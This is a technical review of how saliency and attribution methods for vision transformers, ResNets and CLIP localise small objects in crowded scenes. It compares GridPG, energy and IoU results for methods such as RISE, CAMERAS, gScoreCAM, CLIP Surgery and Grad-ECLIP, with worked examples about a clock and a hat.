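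The main text of Wróbel and colleagues' paper describes GridPG as a test of whether the point of highest attribution falls on the target object, which would make it a version of the pointing game. The appendix describes it differently, in line with the original definition, as the average share of positive attribution in the correct tile. The test used 500 grids of 2 by 2 photographs. Since the appendix gives the formula and procedure, the figures are best read as shares, with a chance level of 25 percent. The table shows them next to the energy scores, which use boxes on single ImageNet photographs. ViT-B and DeiT-III are vision transformers of the same size with different training, and LeGrad is a method that sums gradients of the attention maps over the layers.

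| Method | ViT-B, GridPG | ViT-B, energy | DeiT-III, GridPG | DeiT-III, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 55.3 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 68.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 58.5 | 31.7 | 68.1 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 77.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 55.0 | 80.8 | 52.3 | 81.9 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 65.8 | 82.4 |

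The plain gradient methods score only slightly above chance on the grids, in line with Rao and colleagues' results for convolutional networks at the input. Even DAVE, the best method here, puts about 40 percent of its positive attribution on the wrong tiles with ViT-B and 34 percent with DeiT-III.

The methods rank differently on the two measures. On ViT-B, LeGrad is second on energy and fourth on GridPG, and the reverse is true of AttnLRP. The rankings differ most on DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, to which Wróbel and colleagues added a linear classifier. On this model, LeGrad has the second-highest energy score of the seven methods (82.3) but the lowest GridPG score (29.0), which is barely above chance.

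One likely reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that the energy score on ImageNet requires little discrimination between objects. Sakowicz's master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (2022), found that the boxes in the ImageNet validation set cover 47 percent of the image on average, and that no image has boxes for more than one class. A uniform map would therefore score about 47 on energy, and a map that highlights the main object regardless of the target could score much higher. Highlighting main objects regardless of the target gives no advantage on a grid, which contains four of them. A high energy score on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a method isolates objects in crowded scenes, unless its GridPG score is also high.

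GridPG scores also depend heavily on the model. B-cos networks replace linear layers with layers that push the weights to align with the input, so that the weights themselves can serve as an explanation. On the B-cos vision transformer, this built-in explanation scored 79.7 and DAVE scored 84.0. On a version that begins with convolutional layers, they scored 87.7 and 88.4. The same input × gradient method scored 32.7 on the standard ViT-B and 55.7 on the B-cos transformer.

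That rise could mean that gradients are less noisy in B-cos networks, which would reduce map error, or that these networks rely less on neighbouring tiles, which would reduce context use. GridPG can't distinguish between the two. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work, but the 40 percent that DAVE puts on the wrong tiles for ViT-B is ambiguous in the same way. Some of it may correctly show that the model mixes evidence from all four photographs.

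### How random masks credit the neighbours

RISE put attribution on impossible tiles at every depth because it scores a region by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever the clock is visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask shows or hides each object with equal probability. The clock's score is 1. The hat's score is 0.5 even though the hat has no influence on the output, because the clock is visible in half of the masks that show the hat.

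In a 2 by 2 grid, the target tile would get 1 and the other three would get 0.5 each, for a GridPG score of 1/2.5, or 0.40. The highest point would still lie on the target. This helps explain why RISE can do well in the pointing game but poorly on GridPG, which counts all the attribution on neighbouring tiles. In this example, subtracting the average output over all masks would remove the even background.

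Subtraction wouldn't remove the uneven part, which comes from chance. With only ten masks, the hat might be visible five times, four of them together with the clock, and score 0.8. A patch of wall might also be visible five times but only once with the clock, and score 0.2. The model would then appear to rely on the hat but not on the wall. Using more masks reduces these chance differences. With 1,000 masks, the number Rao and colleagues used, scores in this example would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02. On a real photograph, the output also varies with everything else that a mask hides, so the noise is larger. In the AggAtt pictures, RISE localised well for about half of the images and produced noisy maps for the rest.

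Sakowicz uses the term "saliency misattribution" for an effect of RISE's random sampling. The thesis proposes a variant that hides irregular polygons instead of squares, partly to outline objects more precisely. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet50, the variant did slightly worse than RISE in the pointing game (0.860 against 0.873), but better on tests that remove or restore the highlighted pixels. A polygon mask can still leave a neighbouring object visible along with the target, and the neighbour can then receive credit for the target.

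The sliding-square method avoids the problem because it covers only one place at a time. If covering the hat doesn't change the output, the hat's attribution is zero. On DiFull this worked almost perfectly at the input, where the square was 16 pixels wide. At deeper layers, Rao and colleagues used a square of 5 by 5 cells, which covers a larger share of the much smaller feature maps and more often straddles two tiles. A cell in the neighbouring tile then receives credit for a change that the target tile caused.

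### Information that moves before the map is read

Many attribution maps score each image region using the cell or token at the matching position in a deep layer, which assumes that it mainly carries information about that region. In a vision transformer, attention mixes the tokens, so by the last layer the token at a hat's position may hold information about a neighbouring clock. A method that credits that token would then mark the hat for evidence that came from the clock's pixels.

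Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how far information spreads in this way. Their experiment concerns parts of one object, such as a bird's head and wing, and not neighbouring objects. The title refers to the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another that belongs with it. Aniraj and colleagues used photographs of birds from a dataset called CUB and of faces from one called CelebA, both with labels for attributes such as bill shape, wing colour or wearing a hat. They divided each bird or face into parts and obtained a description of each part from a frozen model in two ways:

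- In late masking, the model processes the whole image, and the researchers then average the tokens that lie inside the part.
- In early masking, they cut the attention links between parts in every layer, so a part's description can contain only what its own patches show.

They then trained simple linear classifiers to predict the attributes from each part's description. Part specificity is the precision of these predictions from the correct part minus the precision from the other parts:

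$$PS = \text{mAP}_{\text{correct part}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{other parts}}$$

Here mAP is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the wing tokens predict the shape of the bill as well as the head tokens do, the specificity for the bill is zero. A low value doesn't prove leakage by itself, because a bird's wing colour may help predict its head colour. Early masking is the control because it leaves such natural correlations in place and removes only the exchange of information inside the model.

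| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised specificity for all seven models that allowed the comparison. Aniraj and colleagues summarise the increase as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but their figures range from 1.2 to 3.7 times for birds and from 4 to 15 times for faces. Only DINOv3 exceeds threefold on birds. They suggest that the effect is smaller for birds because head and wing colours naturally tend to go together, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.

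A second experiment used chest X-rays, where the parts are regions of the image and radiologists have outlined the signs of disease. Aniraj and colleagues checked how often the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the radiologists' outline. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the average rose from 0.53 with late masking to 0.62 with early masking. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), it rose from 0.40 to 0.90. The pneumothorax values for all models are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they come from very few images, so the average is more reliable.

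The linear classifiers show what information the tokens contain, but not whether the model's output depends on it. Aniraj and colleagues did not measure attribution maps, so their figures can't be converted into an amount of leakage from a clock to a hat. A clock and a hat appear together much less regularly than a head and a wing, so their features may be less entangled. But attention does not stop at the edge of an object, and Aniraj and colleagues cite earlier work in which the features of two objects became entangled because the objects often appeared together.

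Information moving between tokens can produce either kind of leakage. If the token at the hat's position carries evidence about the clock, a map that marks the hat is wrong. If the token at the clock's position has absorbed information about the hat and the classifier uses it, the model is relying on context, and a map read from the last layer would hide this by marking only the clock. DiFull cannot detect errors of this kind because it stops information from crossing between tiles. DiPart allows some crossing, but in the convolutional networks that Rao and colleagues tested, it occurs mainly near the borders, while attention in a transformer can connect opposite corners of the grid.

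## Small objects: map resolution and the evidence from clocks and hats

Even if no information moved between tokens, a coarse map would put some of the clock's attribution on its surroundings, because it cannot mark less than a whole cell. The amount depends on the width of the cells and the clock's position relative to them.

### The limit set by the grid

In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a method finds exactly the right cells, giving the same score to every cell the clock touches and zero to the rest. If the 28-pixel clock fits inside one cell, it fills 784 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, and 77 percent of the score lies on the clock. If it straddles the corner where four cells meet, those cells cover 4,096 pixels, and the clock's share drops to 19 percent. The other 81 percent falls on the wall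 or the hat. If the model used only the clock, that 81 percent is an error caused entirely by the grid.

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches has a finer grid. The clock touches at least 2 by 2 patches, which again gives 77 percent, and at most 3 by 3, which gives 34 percent.

The 77 percent case is rare on the coarse grid. A 28-pixel clock fits inside a 32-pixel cell at only 5 of the 32 possible horizontal offsets and 5 of the 32 vertical ones. It therefore lies in a single cell about 2 percent of the time and across four cells 71 percent of the time. If every offset is equally likely, the share of the score on the clock is:

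| Cell width | Grid | Best position | Worst position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 7 by 7 | 77% | 19% | 26% |
| 16 pixels | 14 by 14 | 77% | 34% | 45% |
| 8 pixels | 28 by 28 | 77% | 49% | 66% |

Assuming that a map marks every cell the clock touches equally is harsh when the clock barely crosses a border. If the clock starts in the middle of a 32-pixel cell and moves three pixels right and three down, a one-pixel strip enters the neighbouring cells, and the share of the map on the clock falls from 77 to 19 percent. A map that weighted each cell by how much of the clock it contained would still have 66 percent on the clock. But if the clock lay equally across four cells, the weighted map would also have only 19 percent on it.

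The grid must still be enlarged to the size of the image. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out that the image has 1,024 times as many pixels as a 7 by 7 map has values, so interpolation generates 99.9 percent of the final map. Wróbel and colleagues enlarged the patch-level maps in their tests with bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell's score into the neighbouring cells and so widens the marked area. For a clock in the middle of a single 32-pixel cell, this reduces the share on the clock from 77 to about 47 percent.

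Newer networks still have this problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers. It reports that three transformer designs that process images at several scales, Swin, PVT-v2 and EfficientViT, all end in 7 by 7 maps.

### Finer grids and their costs

One remedy is to compute the map from an earlier layer. A layer with 8-pixel cells would raise the average share on the clock to 66 percent if the method still chose the right cells, but that is a large assumption. Jalwana and colleagues note that layers close to the input are insensitive to class, which is why most methods of this kind use deep, coarse layers. A map from an early layer may outline the hat as sharply as the clock. This fits Rao and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM localises well only near the final layer.

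Another option is to enlarge the photograph before the network processes it. At 448 by 448 pixels the clock is 56 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel cell covers only 16 pixels of the original. This can add real detail if the camera recorded more than 224 pixels across. But many networks were trained on images of one size. *QLIP* (2025), which proposes a modified image encoder for CLIP, describes how the original encoder was trained at a fixed resolution and became biased towards medium-sized features. It measures the effect by comparing CLIP's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent an image) for the same picture at two resolutions. If the embedding changes, the score changes too, and the finer map explains a different score from the one the user asked about. Enlarging the image also requires much more computation in a vision transformer, because doubling the width and height gives four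 times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs of patches for attention to compare.

CAMERAS combines maps from several image sizes instead of relying on one. For a 224-pixel image, the method works as follows:

1. Enlarge the image in up to seven steps, to a maximum of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
2. At each size, check that the network still predicts the same class, and skip the size if it doesn't.
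3. Record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the gradient of the class score at every cell.
4. Resize both to 224 by 224 pixels and average them over the sizes, which gives $\bar{A}_k$ and $\bar{W}_k$ for feature map $k$.
5. Multiply them pixel by pixel and add up the results:

$$\Psi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar{W}_k \odot \bar{A}_k\Big)$$

At the largest size, a 32-pixel cell corresponds to about 7 pixels of the original image, so the clock spans roughly four cells in each direction. The final map is less sharp because it also averages in coarser maps from the smaller sizes. Like Layer-CAM, CAMERAS keeps a separate gradient for each location. These gradients are noisy, and Jalwana and colleagues rely on the averaging to reduce the noise.

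In the pointing game on difficult COCO images, CAMERAS scored 66.4 percent with ResNet50, compared with 53.6 for contrastive Excitation Backprop, the best of the older methods. With VGG16 it scored 50.7, only slightly above Grad-CAM's 49.0. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet being the better classifier. Another possible reason is that VGG16 already has a 14 by 14 final map, so a method that adds resolution has less to improve. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't separate the effect of the larger images from that of keeping local gradients.

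Computing the map takes up to seven forward and backward passes, the largest on an image with about 20 times as many pixels. The map averages explanations for several inputs, and the check in step 2 only ensures that the predicted class stays the same. The network could recognise a clock from its surroundings at 224 pixels and from its dial at 1,000, and the average would then describe neither prediction exactly.

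A better pointing score is also weak evidence of less leakage. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the highest point of some methods' maps fell inside the object's box every time, yet only about half of their positive attribution lay inside the object's exact outline. No method had more than 60 percent there, and Grad-CAM's apparent lead largely disappeared. The boxes in that test were large and central, so the highest point was very likely to fall inside them.

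### Choosing among CLIP's feature maps

A finer grid helps only if the method combines the right feature maps. This is difficult in CLIP because a single feature map can respond to many kinds of detail, including written words. Chen, Li and colleagues dealt with this in *gScoreCAM* (2022) by discarding most of the maps. They worked mainly with RN50x16, a convolutional version of CLIP that takes 384-pixel images and ends in 3,072 feature maps of 12 by 12 cells.

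Their method builds on Score-CAM, which needs more than 3,000 forward passes on this model because it runs one masked image for every feature map. gScoreCAM first runs one backward pass, averages the gradient of the image-text score over each feature map, and keeps the 300 maps with the highest averages. It then applies Score-CAM to those 300:

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{top } 300} \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)\, A_i, \qquad s_i = f(x \odot A_i^{\text{up}})$$

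Here $A_i^{\text{up}}$ is the feature map at image size, $x$ is the image, and $f$ is CLIP's score for the masked image and the text.

To test localisation on COCO, Chen and colleagues gave CLIP the name of an object and drew a box around the largest connected region of the resulting map that scored above an automatic threshold. The box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. The appendix to *gScoreCAM* adds a test on ten kinds of scenery, such as sky, road and sea, from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. On average, the COCO objects cover 4.9 percent of the image and the scenery covers 17.5 percent.

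| Method | COCO, correct boxes | ADE20K, mean IoU | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 20.8% | 0.216 | 7.4 |
| Score-CAM | 20.4% | 0.190 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.6% | 0.141 | 0.2 |
| Layer-CAM | 9.2% | 0.061 | 0.8 |
| RISE | 7.3% | not reported | 166.6 |

The COCO column gives the share of boxes that pass a threshold, while the ADE20K column gives an average overlap, so comparing them can't show whether the method does better on small objects or on large areas. The ADE20K result is also modest, since a region covering the whole image would have a mean IoU of about 0.175.

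On COCO, the best method still failed for nearly four out of five objects. Its lead over Score-CAM is too small to matter, since Score-CAM scored higher, 20.7 to 20.3 percent, when Chen and colleagues replaced the automatic threshold with the best fixed one for each method. The best method's clear advantage is speed. Even 300 feature maps chosen at random gave 18.6 percent, so most of the accuracy comes from Score-CAM's weighting and only about two points from choosing maps by gradient.

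The grid explains some of the failures on very small objects. Scaled up to a 384-pixel image, the clock is 48 pixels wide and overlaps two or three 32-pixel cells in each direction. A box around just those cells would reach an IoU of 0.5 only if the clock overlapped two cells in both directions, which happens at about 28 percent of positions. A map could therefore highlight the right cells and still fail, although interpolation can move the border.

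Resolution was probably not the main obstacle for COCO objects in general, though. Maps from a smaller CLIP model, RN50x4, have only 9 by 9 cells, yet gScoreCAM found slightly more objects with them (22.2 percent). Chen and colleagues also measured how well individual feature maps overlapped the target. A random map had an IoU of 0.145, and the best had 0.76. Picking the best map required knowing where the object was, but the gap suggests that, for objects of ordinary size, how the maps are weighted matters more than how fine the grid is.

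gScoreCAM did have an advantage in crowded pictures. The IoU of every method fell as the number of object classes rose, but gScoreCAM's fell least, and with four or more classes its median was about 0.03 above Score-CAM's. It also had a higher IoU than Score-CAM on objects that Chen and colleagues classed as small. That group included everything up to a third of the image, about 21 times the clock's area, and contained 94 percent of the COCO objects in the test. It therefore says almost nothing about objects the size of a clock.

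The clearest example in the gScoreCAM paper is a tennis racket. Given the words "tennis racket", Score-CAM marked both the racket and the court, and its box had an IoU of 0.0. gScoreCAM's box had an IoU of 0.649, so at most about 35 percent of it lay outside the racket's box. Score-CAM's zero probably exaggerates the difference, because the scoring method draws only one box, around the largest marked region. Marks on the racket therefore don't count if the marks on the court are larger.

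It is also unclear whether marking the court was a mistake. CLIP may use a court as evidence for a racket, and some of the 2,772 discarded feature maps may have carried that evidence. Leaving out the court raises a map's IoU whether or not CLIP uses the court as evidence.

### Published clocks, hats and similar items

Few published maps have a clock or a hat as their target. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) includes a clock, and *Improving Pedestrian Attribute Recognition With Weakly-Supervised Multi-Scale Attribute-Specific Localization* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) includes hats. The table lists them alongside small items from the CAMERAS and gScoreCAM papers.

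| Target | Model and method | Did neighbours stay unmarked? | Count behind the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | CLIP ViT-B/16, second-order attributions | Not reported for this picture | Average energy score for the class, shown in a chart |
| Hat, backpack, plastic bag | BN-Inception, with a learned box for each attribute | Not measured | None for location |
| Volleyball, spotlight, loafer | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, CAMERAS | Not measured | None for these items |
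| Tennis racket | CLIP RN50x16, gScoreCAM | Mostly, judging by the box | IoU for this image, accuracy over all COCO classes |

The hat pictures are surveillance images of pedestrians. Tang and colleagues trained a network to recognise 51 attributes, such as "hat" or "backpack", using whole-picture labels that gave no locations. For each attribute, they added small modules at three depths of a convolutional network. Each module predicts the position and size of a box, extracts the features inside it, and uses them to predict whether the person has the attribute. The shallow layers supply detail. The deepest layer supplies context but has only 8 by 4 cells for the whole picture, so the network passes deep features back to the shallower layers before the modules place their boxes.

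Tang and colleagues show a few of these boxes and report that they fall on hats, backpacks and plastic bags despite extreme occlusion in some of the pictures. They did not count how often the boxes were right. For "bald head", a label that applied to only 0.4 percent of the images, they show boxes that missed the head at two of the three levels.

The full system's recognition accuracy for "hat", measured as the average of the rates for people with and without a hat, was 12.4 points higher than the plain network's. This is consistent with well-placed boxes but doesn't prove that the boxes were well placed, because the system also gained other components. Over all attributes, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 81.9 percent, and removing the localisation modules lowered it to 78.9, so the modules account for about half of the gain.

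Unlike the other maps in the table, these boxes are part of the model's own computation. A module classifies using only the features inside its box. But those features may already contain information from outside the box, and the network also has a branch that uses the whole picture. A box around a hat would normally include some of the wearer's face and hair, and the test doesn't separate these from the hat.

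The CAMERAS pictures have even less evidence to support them. Jalwana and colleagues present the volleyball, spotlight and loafer as examples of precise mapping of small or complex shapes, but the paper's pointing scores cover VOC and COCO classes, with no separate scores for these items.

### Second-order attributions for CLIP

The evidence for the clock example is more systematic. CLIP encodes images and text separately, then multiplies their embeddings to get a score. An ordinary map explains the score for a whole caption, so with "a clock above a hat" it can't show which word made a region matter. Moeller and colleagues instead calculate a contribution for each pairing of an image patch with a word.

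They extend integrated gradients to both encoders at once. Let $a$ be the image, $b$ the text, $r^a$ a black image and $r^b$ a text of meaningless placeholder tokens. The contribution of image value $i$ together with text value $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r^a_i)\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b_j - r^b_j)$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which number $k$ in the image embedding changes with image value $i$ along the path from $r^a$ to $a$, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the corresponding rate for the text. Adding up the values that belong to one patch and one word gives the contribution of that pair. If the black image and the empty text have scores near zero, the contributions add up to approximately the score for the image and caption.

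A small example shows the difference from an ordinary map. Suppose the clock patch contributes $(2, 0)$ to the image embedding and the hat patch contributes $(1, 1)$. The word "clock" contributes $(3, -4)$ to the text embedding and "hat" contributes $(0, 2)$. Multiplying each patch by each word gives:

| | "clock" | "hat" | Whole caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock patch | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hat patch | −1 | 2 | 1 |

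The score is 7. The map for the whole caption marks both objects as positive, but the map for "clock" marks the hat as slightly negative.

In practice, Moeller and colleagues apply the formula to the second-to-last layer of each encoder rather than to pixels. They acknowledge that a token in that layer no longer corresponds strictly to its position in the image. The mixing that Aniraj and colleagues measured can therefore affect these maps too.

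The main test used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO. Each object tested had to be the only one of its class in the picture and have a box larger than one patch. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had a median energy score of 72 percent, and the map's highest point was on the object 79 percent of the time. With ViT-B/32, which has patches twice as wide, the figures were 64 and 69 percent. The drop fits the resolution calculation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

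The clock picture comes from a ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION, a large collection of web images and captions. The method failed to find the clock with this model. Moeller and colleagues then trained the model further on COCO images and captions, without using object locations, and the new map clearly marked the clock. Across all classes, the median energy score rose from 49 to 71 percent. Clock was one of the five classes that improved most, along with horse, bench, giraffe and airplane. The paper plots the average for clocks but doesn't give it in the text.

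The patch size and the attribution method were the same before and after the extra training, so neither can explain the change by itself. The training must have changed how the model matched the word to the picture. A poor map of a small object can therefore be a sign that the model hasn't connected the object with its name.

Before the extra training, the class averages were highest for sheep (0.92), bears and elephants, and lowest for snowboards (0.07), cell phones and baseball bats. Size probably accounts for part of this order, because the energy scores are not corrected for the larger share that a bigger object gets by chance. But bench and airplane were among the classes that gained most from the training, so size can't be the whole explanation.

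Moeller and colleagues also used pictures with at least two different objects to measure the attribution between the word for one object and the box around another. It was negative in 65.6 percent of cases, and in 70.1 percent after training on COCO, so the other object often counted as evidence against the word, as in the small example. In the remaining cases, it was generally positive.

Of the roughly 200 failures per model (objects with energy scores below 0.2), about half were in scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where the same things usually appear together. Covered or partly visible objects made up a much smaller share. Moeller and colleagues sorted these cases by eye, so the proportions are approximate.

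### What CLIP retains of a small object

A correct map should mark a small clock only if the embedding contains enough information about it. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025) tests this with ComCO, a set of about 190,000 artificial images. Each image contains two to five objects from 72 types, including hat and clock, and one object is deliberately larger than the others. The large object's position varies, so its size doesn't predict its location.

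The researchers trained single-layer classifiers to name the objects from CLIP's image embedding alone, with one classifier for the large object and another for each small one. In images with two objects, the results for eight versions of CLIP were:

| Model | Large object | Small object |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 99.8% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.8% | 41.3% |
| Range for all eight models | 99.6–100% | 26.4–42.4% |

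Random guessing among 72 types would be right about 1.4 percent of the time, so the embedding contains information about the small object, but much less than about the large one. The results are averages over all types, with no separate figures for clocks or hats.

In images with five objects, the accuracy for small ones fell to between 9 and 29 percent. This drop is harder to interpret because a classifier for "small object 1" has to identify which of the four small objects that is. If the order is arbitrary, it couldn't do so reliably even with a perfect embedding. The images with two objects don't have this problem.

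A single-layer classifier is a suitable test because CLIP's own score is nearly as simple. CLIP scales the image embedding and a fixed text embedding to the same length, then takes their dot product. If a classifier trained for the task can't detect the small clock from the image embedding, CLIP is unlikely to do much better with the text embedding for "clock". In that case, a map that gives the clock little attribution could be correct, and a finer grid would only show the clock's weak contribution more clearly.

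A second test in the same study compared each two-object image with images of the single objects. The image of the large object was the closer match in 83 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) similarly concludes, from class activation maps of ordinary photographs, that CLIP starts with the most conspicuous object and encodes the context along with it. CLIP's map for "motorcycle" also covers the rider, its map for "person" barely marks anyone, and its map for "boat" includes the surroundings. These examples are weaker evidence than the ComCO classifier results, because a class activation map can spread onto a rider even when the model used only the motorcycle.

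## Crowded scenes: separating one named object from the others

Suppose the room contains two hats, one on the person in front of the clock and one on a shelf. A class-specific map changes with the target class, so the map for "hat" leaves out the clock. An instance-specific map changes with the individual object, so a map for the hat on the shelf also leaves out the hat on the person.

If an image contains two hats, one worn and one on a shelf, a class-specific map can't single out either of them, because the classifier has only one output for "hat" and both hats contribute to it. If the worn hat adds 4 points to the score and the hat on the shelf adds 3, a correct map marks both. To isolate one hat, a researcher needs an output that depends mainly on that hat, such as an object detector's score for one box or CLIP's score for a text that fits only one of them.

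Adding a description to the text doesn't always isolate one object. In one picture from *Grad-ECLIP*, the map for "toy" marks all three toys, and adding a colour to the text picks out the right one. In a picture of several horses, however, "young horse" strengthens the marks on the young horse but leaves the other horses marked.

A test on 60 COCO images suggests why. The researchers combined the maps for two single words and compared the result with the map for the phrase. For adjectives and nouns that fitted the picture, adding the two maps gave a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the phrase map, while multiplying them gave 0.787. Suppose every horse scores 5 on the map for "horse" and only the young one scores 4 on the map for "young". Adding gives the young horse 9 and the others 5, whereas multiplying gives 20 and 0. The test counts against the idea that CLIP marks only regions that fit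 both words, but it doesn't prove that the maps simply add up, because taking the larger of the two values at each point matched almost as well as adding (0.962).

### Why raw CLIP maps mark the background

The simplest CLIP map shows the cosine similarity between the text's vector and the vector that the image encoder produces for each patch of the image. In *A closer look at the explainability of Contrastive language-image pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such maps tend to score the background above the object. They measured this with the score contrast, which is the mean score on the object minus the mean score elsewhere. With ViT-B/16 on COCO, it averaged −23.4 percent on a scale from −100 to 100.

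As *Grad-ECLIP* points out, CLIP's score uses only the classification token from the last layer. Training therefore never compares the final patch vectors with a caption, and does little to make them match the text. A map made from those vectors isn't a breakdown of CLIP's score.

Li and colleagues trace the preference for the background to the attention layers. Each token there has a query, a key and a value, and it receives more of another token's value when its query matches that token's key more closely. CLIP learns from whole images and captions, with no signal about individual regions, so a query on an object can match keys in the background. They found that in the last layer, most of the attention from the highest-scoring patch usually went to the background.

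Raw maps also have bright spots in places unrelated to the text. When Li and colleagues replaced the class name with an empty string, very similar spots appeared. An empty string names no object, so these spots can't be evidence for a particular class.

### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery, the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes how the map is computed without retraining the model. The first change concerns attention. In place of queries and keys, it compares the tokens' values $V$ with each other:

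$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V$$

Here $s$ is a scale factor. Each token now draws mainly on itself and on tokens with similar content. These modified layers form a second path alongside the original, starting at layer 7. The second path also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, because their outputs matched the correct labels poorly. The original path still runs, so CLIP's score stays the same.

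The second change removes what the categories share. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the similarity between patch $i$ and class name $t$, with $N$ names in the list. Written in terms of these similarities, the new score is

$$S_{i,t} = c_{i,t} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} w_u\,c_{i,u}$$

The weights $w_u$ average 1 and are larger for classes that CLIP considers more likely in the image. With two class names and equal weights, the calculation might look like this:

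| Patch | "Clock" before | "Hat" before | Average | "Clock" after | "Hat" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spot on the wall | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, the spot on the wall scores almost as high for "clock" as the clock does. Afterwards, the spot scores zero, and the hat counts against "clock".

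The map for "clock" now depends on the other names in the list. Removing "hat" would change the map, even though CLIP's similarity score for "clock" would stay the same. With only one text, Li and colleagues subtract the similarity to the empty string instead. Neither version can separate two hats, because both match the word "hat" and the subtraction lowers their scores by about the same amount. The modified attention may even blend them, because tokens on one hat attend to similar tokens on the other.

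Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with outlined objects and scenery:

| Version | Mean IoU | Score contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP map | 15.8% | −16.7% |
| Modified attention path | 43.5% | 31.2% |
| Removal of shared features | 15.9% | −18.2% |
| Both | 46.3% | 34.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the attention path. Removing the shared features adds less than 3 points of overlap, and has almost no effect without the attention path. On COCO, the complete method raised mean IoU from 9.7 to 35.2 percent. On the same model, Grad-CAM scored 9.9 percent and gScoreCAM scored 13.6 percent. These figures show much better agreement with the object's outline, but they don't measure how much of the remaining error falls on neighbouring objects.

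The main objection is that CLIP doesn't use the second path to compute its score. *Grad-ECLIP* argues that altering the architecture makes the explanation less interpretable, and that the regions a similarity map highlights may not have contributed to the prediction. A CLIP Surgery map could outline the hat well even if the original score came partly from the face below it.

A map can stray further from what CLIP relied on when another model redraws it. Li and colleagues turned their maps into prompts for the Segment Anything Model, which draws an object's outline from a few given points. Points scoring above 0.8 marked the object, and an equal number of the lowest-scoring points marked the background. The outline follows edges that the segmentation model found, so if CLIP had relied only on a hat's brim, the outline could still include the whole hat. The extra step also didn't improve localisation.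 On PASCAL Context, the outlines reached a mean IoU of 40.7 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the maps themselves, though the two tests removed shared features in slightly different ways.

### Grad-ECLIP and cluster-based maps

Grad-ECLIP starts from CLIP's matching score and works backwards. In the last attention layer, the classification token receives a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors. The method estimates what each patch contributed to that sum:

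1. Compute the gradient of the matching score with respect to each number $c$ in the sum. This gives a weight $w_c$ that is large where a change would raise the score most.
2. Compare the classification token's query with each patch's key, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. This gives a weight $\lambda_i$ for each patch.
3. Multiply the patch's values $v_{ic}$ by both weights, add up the results and keep the positive part:

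$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Step 2 replaces the real attention weights, which softmax concentrates on very few patches, with rescaled match values. If three patches had match values of 10, 8 and 2, softmax would give them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. Rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which makes the second patch much more visible than its real weight would.

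The researchers compared the maps with object outlines on 12,419 images from ImageNet-S:

| Method | Pointing | Energy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_i$ | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.331 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.347 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.125 |

Grad-ECLIP puts more of its score on the object, while CLIP Surgery covers more of the object, which raises its IoU. Most of Grad-ECLIP's lead in energy score comes from the patch weight $\lambda_i$. Like DAVE's energy scores on ImageNet, these results give little evidence of how well a method tells neighbouring objects apart.

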